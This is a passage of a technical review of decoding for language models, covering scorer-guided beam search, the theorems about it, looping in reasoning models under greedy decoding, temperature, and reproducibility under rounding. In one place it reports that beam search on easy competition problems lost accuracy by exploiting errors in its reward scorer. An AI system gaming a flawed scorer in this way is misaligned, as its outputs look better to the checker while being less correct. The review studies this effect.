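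At the second step of one high-school biology question, Mistral-7B's search narrowly chose a path to a wrong option (−3.041) over a path to the correct one (−3.050). Across 2,770 selections in that subject, the top two candidates' scores were less than 0.1 apart 44.3% of the time.

The paper also examined 25 questions that the model got right at width 1 and wrong at width 4. The wrong solutions consistently had better perplexity scores. This is weak evidence of a bias, because a search that keeps high-scoring steps should find higher scores than a single sample, whether or not its answers are right. The paper did not measure D or s for either scorer, so the results fit its formula but do not test it precisely.

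### Easy and hard questions

Snell and colleagues compared beam search guided by their own process reward model with best-of-N, which used that model's scores instead of probability to choose among complete solutions. They tested both methods on 500 competition mathematics problems, which they sorted into five difficulty levels by PaLM 2's success rate over 2,048 sampled solutions per problem.

On easy problems, beam search lost accuracy as it used more computation, which suggests it was exploiting errors in the scorer. It beat best-of-N on problems of medium and fairly high difficulty. Neither method made much progress on the hardest problems. This pattern makes sense if search helps mainly when the model can write a correct next step but often doesn't. On easy problems, most complete solutions are already right, so a flawed scorer can do more harm.

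Snell and colleagues chose the best method for each level of difficulty and, at some budgets, almost matched best-of-N with a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less computation.

Wider beams have also failed to improve accuracy in larger and more recent models. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy dropped sharply in the reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam was wider than 2. Accuracy stayed flat or declined in GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. These results do not rule out gains from a more reliable scorer, since the scorer mattered so much in the smaller chat-tuned models.

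### What the theorems assume

Mathematical results about guided beam search conflict, partly because they assume different ways of scoring partial text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that beam search can fail even when the scorer makes no errors. In that paper, the score for a partial text is the average reward the model would earn by completing it at random. A process reward model learns this score if it is trained on random completions.

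In a small version of their example, the model writes a text by making ten random choices between 0 and 1. A text that begins with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last five choices are also 0, and nothing otherwise. A text that begins with 1 always earns 1/16. The average future reward is 1/32 after a 0 and 1/16 after a 1, so the scorer correctly rates 1 higher. By the fifth choice, a beam of width 16 or less has dropped every text that begins with 0, so it ends with a reward of 1/16. Sampling texts in proportion to their probability times their reward earns the reward of 1 a third of the time.

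The scorer is accurate for random completions, but the search doesn't complete texts at random. It could have followed the 0 and then selected the rare good ending. Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search can also do better than sampling in other cases.

This failure depends on partial credit, so it doesn't occur on problems where an answer is either right or wrong. There, the score is the probability of finishing correctly. A partial text's score is the average of the scores its possible next tokens lead to, so at least one next token leads to a score as high or higher. If the search considers every token, its best score never falls. A search that starts with a score above zero therefore ends with one, and a finished answer with a score above zero must be right. On a test like GSM8K, guided search can fail only if the scorer is wrong or the search never considers the right step.

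Scorers make errors, and beam search can't recover a path it has dropped. Rohatgi and colleagues propose a random walk that sometimes erases tokens and tries again, so that later scores can correct an early mistake. They prove that this limits how much scorer errors build up over long texts.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove a result in favor of beam search in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*. In their version, the model's log-probability ranks partial texts, and a reward model scores only the finished ones. The algorithm estimates token probabilities by sampling and ignores tokens that rarely appear in the samples.

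Beam search's advantage over best-of-N grows with the length of the answer. If the correct answer has 40 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, a complete sample matches it about once in 7,500 attempts. Beam search can find the tokens one at a time, and each is easy to find. He et al. prove that the number of samples needed to keep the correct answer in the beam grows only polynomially with length, while the known guarantees for best-of-N can require exponentially many samples.

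The proof by He and colleagues assumes that at every length, the opening of the correct answer is more probable than any other opening. Under that assumption, greedy decoding with exact probabilities would always return the correct answer, because the most probable token at each step would be the correct one. They need a search only because they assume the program can't read the probabilities directly. The theorem therefore doesn't cover questions where beam search might improve on greedy decoding, or those where the model's most probable answer is false. They also prove that without the assumption about openings, a search of width 1 can lose the right answer no matter how many samples it draws.

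He and colleagues also ran a small experiment with the base model Qwen3-1.7B on 500 matrix multiplications. Plain beam search of width 2 solved 37.2%, and their filtered version solved 38.8%. With similar numbers of generated tokens, best-of-N solved 33.2% and a majority vote 30.4%. All methods sampled at temperature 1.3, which harms methods that sample complete answers more than a search that keeps the most frequent tokens at each step. At a lower temperature, voting and best-of-N might have closed the gap. The experiment did not include greedy decoding, which avoids this problem and uses a fraction of the computation.

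## Greedy decoding in models that reason at length

Greedy decoding usually beats sampling at temperature 1 on short arithmetic problems, but it is a poor default for models that reason at length. Under greedy decoding, open reasoning models often get stuck repeating the same text, especially when the model is small and the problem is hard. Adding some randomness prevents most of these loops, and developers recommend it. Greedy decoding also isn't fully reproducible. On a test of 30 competition problems, changes in hardware and batch size alone moved one reasoning model's greedy score by at least 20 points.

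### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, ran nine open reasoning models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They generated 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures between 0 and 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token string appeared in it at least 20 times. The table shows the results at temperature zero.

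| Model | Looping responses (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10 |
| QwQ-32B | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45 |

Models looped less at higher temperatures, and larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. Most of the models are distilled, meaning that a student model learned from text written by a teacher model, usually a larger one. QwQ-32B is the teacher of the two OpenThinker3 models. A student that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. The 26-point gap between OpenThinker3-1.5B and QwQ-32B is about four unpaired standard errors, even if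 the 20 greedy responses to each problem are counted as one.

The definition of a loop affects the rates but not the main pattern. When Pipis and colleagues counted any string of 10 tokens that appeared 10 times as a loop, QwQ-32B's looping rate rose from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the additional cases they inspected were false alarms, such as a formula the model reused legitimately.

Harder problems usually caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its greedy responses to the hardest third of the problems and 13% of those to the easiest third. The Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems because they often started looping after they had found and presented the answer, which they did more often on easy problems. They then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

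A response that loops before reaching an answer is wrong, so a high loop rate limits accuracy. If 76% of responses loop, a model can solve at most about 24% of problems unless it states some answers before looping. Pipis and colleagues plot AIME accuracy against temperature without listing the values, but they note that accuracy can improve substantially with temperature in many reasoning models. In the prompt-selection study described earlier, endless repetition lowered one reasoning model's score by 12 to 18 points.

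### How a hard step leads to repetition

The text used to train reasoning models includes steps that make progress and steps that return to earlier material, such as restating a fact or starting again. Returning to earlier material is easy to learn because that material is already in the text, but knowing which new step to take can be much harder.

Suppose the training text goes back with probability p and otherwise takes the correct step. Suppose also that the model can't tell the correct step from n − 1 similar ones, and that each of the n steps is correct equally often. Training maximizes the average log-probability of the text, which is

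p × log q₀ + ((1 − p) / n) × Σᵢ log qᵢ

where q₀ is the probability that the model gives to going back and qᵢ is the probability that it gives to step i. The maximum is at q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p) / n.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the model goes back with probability 0.30 and takes each new step with probability 0.14. The new steps have a combined probability of 0.70, but greedy decoding picks the single most likely option, which is going back. It then reaches the same decision and makes the same choice again. A model that could identify the correct step would give it a probability of 0.70 and move on. The chewing-gum myth can similarly outrank the truth because the truth's probability is split among many wordings.

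Pipis and colleagues tested this idea by training a small model, with 85 million parameters, to navigate a graph. A line leads from the start to a fork with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. In the training examples, a walker moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and returns to the start with probability 0.3. The trained model struggled to identify the correct branch. With greedy decoding, it went back and forth between the start and the fork and reached the goal in only 5.5% of tests, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. Shortening the branches made the correct one easier to learn, and the loops disappeared.

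OpenThinker3-1.5B behaved similarly on an AIME problem about sorting twelve letters into six two-letter words. It repeated that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order, first in different words and then in identical sentences, until it ran out of tokens. When Pipis and colleagues restarted the model just before the final loop, all five greedy continuations looped again. QwQ-32B continued from the same text five times without looping.

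Duan, Pang and Wei (2026) independently describe a similar sequence in *Circular Reasoning*. They found that loops begin when the reasoning reaches an impasse, and that the model repeats an idea before it repeats the exact words. They use these early signs to predict loops.

### Small errors that recur at similar points

A model can also loop when no step is especially hard. In another version of the graph task, each of the five branches appeared equally often in the training examples, which returned to the start after a wrong branch. An ideal model would give each branch a probability of 0.20, but the trained model gave some branches slightly more and others slightly less.

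These errors tended to repeat, with the same branch ranking first in 80% of consecutive visits to the fork. Greedy decoding therefore kept returning to that branch and reached the goal in only 44% of tests. Errors that changed between visits would have done little harm, because greedy decoding would have tried different branches. The second-ranked branch was also the same in 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never chose it, so the model was not just copying its earlier choices.

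OpenThinker3-1.5B followed a similar pattern on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made the same error several times, each time reaching a contradiction and starting again.

Once a loop starts, it tends to strengthen itself. In two traces that Pipis and colleagues examined, the probability of the top token rose toward 1 as the repetition continued. They reproduced this in the graph task where the correct branch is hard to learn. Making one in a thousand training examples an endless loop was enough to make the probability of going back rise toward 1 over successive visits.

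The graph tasks are much simpler than mathematical reasoning, and Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that other causes probably contribute. They retrained the affected graph models after a reader found a technical error, and the figures here are from the corrected version. The error did not affect the AIME tests.

### What a higher temperature changes

Sampling breaks loops by sometimes choosing a less probable option. In the example with p = 0.3 and n = 5, greedy decoding always goes back. Sampling goes back 90% of the time at temperature 0.2, 42% at 0.6 and 30% at 1. The chance of going back ten times in a row is about 35% at temperature 0.2 and about 0.02% at 0.6.

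The correct step still has a probability of only 0.12 at temperature 0.6 and 0.14 at temperature 1, whereas a well-trained model would give it 0.70. A higher temperature gets the model past this point but does little to make it choose the correct step.

| Training examples | Greedy accuracy (%) | Accuracy at temperature 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct branch hard to learn, no wrong branches tried | 5.5 | about 20 |
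| Correct branch hard to learn, wrong branches sometimes tried | near 0 | 72 |
| All branches equally likely | 44 | about 99 |

In the first task, the training data had no examples of a walker trying another branch, so the model tended to return to its first choice and did no better than chance. In the second, it could recover from a wrong branch, but its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. In the third, the learned probabilities had only small errors, and walks were about as short as they should be. Temperature therefore nearly fixes the problem when the learned probabilities are almost right, but is only a workaround when they are far off.

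The letter problem also shows this limit. Pipis and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from each model, starting just before the final loop, and had GPT-5 check whether each contained an insight needed to solve the problem. At temperature 0.7, one continuation from the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, did, compared with 34 from its teacher, QwQ-32B. At temperature 1, the counts were 8 and 32. More randomness helped the student, but it remained far behind its teacher. On AIME as a whole, the OpenThinker3 students wrote longer responses than QwQ-32B even at temperatures where looping had largely disappeared.

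Randomness is most effective at breaking a loop before the loop has strengthened. Suppose the probability of going back has risen to 0.99 and the five other steps share the remaining 0.01 equally. At temperature 1, the model escapes once in 100 attempts on average. At 0.6, it escapes about once in 6,200, because a temperature below 1 makes improbable steps even less likely.

Better training can remove loops without random sampling. When Pipis and colleagues changed the equal-branch examples to favor branches the walker had not visited, greedy decoding reached the goal every time. They suggest giving student models similar examples or adding hints at steps that are hard for those models.

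### Where greedy decoding loses little

A model that loops on one kind of problem may do well on another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in about half of its greedy AIME responses. But Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found that with greedy decoding it correctly answered 95.0% of 60 questions from ProsQA, a planning test that requires following a chain of logical connections. Three sampling runs at temperature 0.6 averaged 97.2%, or little more than one extra question. The responses were almost equally long with both methods, so greedy decoding probably caused few loops.

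Greedy decoding also seems to be safe for short questions about everyday events. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) asked seven reasoning models which of two explanations better fits the beginning and end of a short story. With greedy decoding, they answered between 82.5% and 89.4% of 160 questions correctly, compared with 78.8% for human participants. Arthur doesn't report the models' accuracy with sampling, so some of them might have done better with it.

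Greedy decoding still produced some extremely long responses in that test. For gpt-oss-20B, the standard deviation of response length across questions was 2,801 tokens with greedy decoding and 224 when Arthur averaged 25 sampled responses per question. Averaging 25 responses reduces random variation by at most a factor of five, which would bring 2,801 down to 560, so it can't explain the whole difference.

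Heavy compression makes loops more common. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models whose weights were stored in 2 bits each instead of 16. Their temperature comparison appears to use the MATH500 benchmark, because the scores match their results on that test.

| 2-bit model and temperature | Accuracy (%) | Looping responses (%) | Average length (tokens) |
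|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, greedy | 60.6 | 28.8 | 10,248 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | 65.0 | 18.0 | 7,325 |
| Qwen3-8B, greedy | 16.0 | 94.6 | 30,140 |
| Qwen3-8B, 0.6 | 17.2 | 90.2 | 28,814 |

Sampling clearly reduced the larger model's repetition and may have improved its accuracy. If there were 500 problems, looping fell by about four unpaired standard errors, while accuracy rose by only 1.4. Sampling did almost nothing for the smaller model, which solved 92.4% of MATH500 before compression. Detecting the loops worked much better. The 8B system's accuracy rose from 17.2% to 74.2% when a program stopped each loop and either returned an answer the model had already found or started again with the uncompressed model.

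A low score can result from a short token limit as well as from looping. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens. The limit cut off every response during the reasoning, and accuracy was 8.4%. A fair comparison of decoding methods needs a limit long enough for ordinary solutions and should report how many responses reach it.

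### Settings that developers recommend

Developers of open reasoning models generally recommend sampling. According to Arthur, the recommended temperature is 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B and 1.0 for gpt-oss-20B. Alimaskina and colleagues followed the Qwen recommendation, with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20. Pipis and colleagues say most developers advise a sufficiently high temperature specifically to avoid loops. These models date from 2025, and the best settings for newer ones may differ.

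A temperature that helps a reasoning model can reduce the accuracy of a chat-tuned model without long reasoning. In the small test by Li, Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B solved 66.7% of 60 mathematics problems with greedy decoding and an average of 60.0% at temperature 0.6.

### Whether greedy runs are reproducible

Greedy decoding can produce different solutions from the same text, although researchers often choose it because it should give the same answer every time. Pipis and colleagues had QwQ-32B continue the letter problem greedily five times from identical text and got two different solutions. One reached the correct answer, and the other missed a case.

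The cause is rounding. Many programs store numbers in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which neighboring values between 1 and 2 are about 0.0078 apart. If a program adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 and then adds 1, the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the two small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back to 1. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order of addition in fast programs depends on the size of the calculation. A prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the computer processes it with other prompts.

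The difference matters when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding chose a different word in each run, and everything after that word could differ too. Long chains of thought contain more near-ties and more text over which the resulting differences can grow.

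Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of the results across these runs. FP32 is a more precise 32-bit format.

| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy, BF16 (points) | AIME 2024 accuracy, FP32 (points) | MATH500 accuracy, BF16 (points) | AIME 2024 length, BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
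| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 119 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 points among 12 runs means the best and worst runs differed by at least 17.5 points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gap was at least six problems, or 20 points. Scores varied much less on MATH500, partly because chance differences average out over 500 problems. The two reasoning models varied more than the chat-tuned ones on AIME, but they could also write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the chat-tuned models.

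Even for the chat-tuned models, this variation has a standard deviation of about half a problem on AIME. Rounding alone could therefore produce a one-problem gap like those by which beam search lost to greedy decoding in the AIME comparisons by Bilal and colleagues.

Rounding changes the text of an answer much more often than its correctness. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and Zhou, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same hardware. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters and three benchmarks, the two formats produced different text for 49% to 100% of prompts. Verma found that switching the software that computes attention, a central operation in these models, changed the text for 39% to 55% of prompts. Many of these changes may not affect the final answer.

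Switching the whole program that runs the model can affect accuracy more. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which one distilled reasoning model's GSM8K scores differed by up to 16.6 points across five such programs. Some of that difference came from the programs' default settings and some from rounding.

Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit precision (FP32) for anyone who reports a single greedy run. In their tests, it made accuracy on AIME identical across all 12 setups and reduced the standard deviation on MATH500 to at most 0.23 points. To save memory, they store the model's weights in 16 bits and convert them to 32 bits for each calculation. They also recommend sampling several times and reporting the average with a margin of error. Sampling also avoids the loops that greedy decoding causes.

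### Beam search on long reasoning

We found only one test of token-level beam search on a reasoning model, Chen and colleagues' comparison on questions about images. Some of beam search's 5.7-point gain on MMMU could come from avoiding loops that greedy decoding fell into. We found no such test on text-only mathematics, where loops have been studied most. *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) reports higher accuracy with up to 68.5% fewer tokens, but its method branches between partial lines of reasoning, so the result isn't evidence about token-level beam search.

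Beam search may loop as well, because each new token in a repeating text is almost certain and barely lowers the text's total probability. Suppose one text in the beam is looping with a probability of 0.999 per token, while another is making progress with 0.95 per token. After 100 tokens, the looping text's probability has grown by a factor of about 150 relative to the other's. Its continuations could then fill the beam and push the other text out. Length normalization doesn't help, because the two unfinished texts are equally long.
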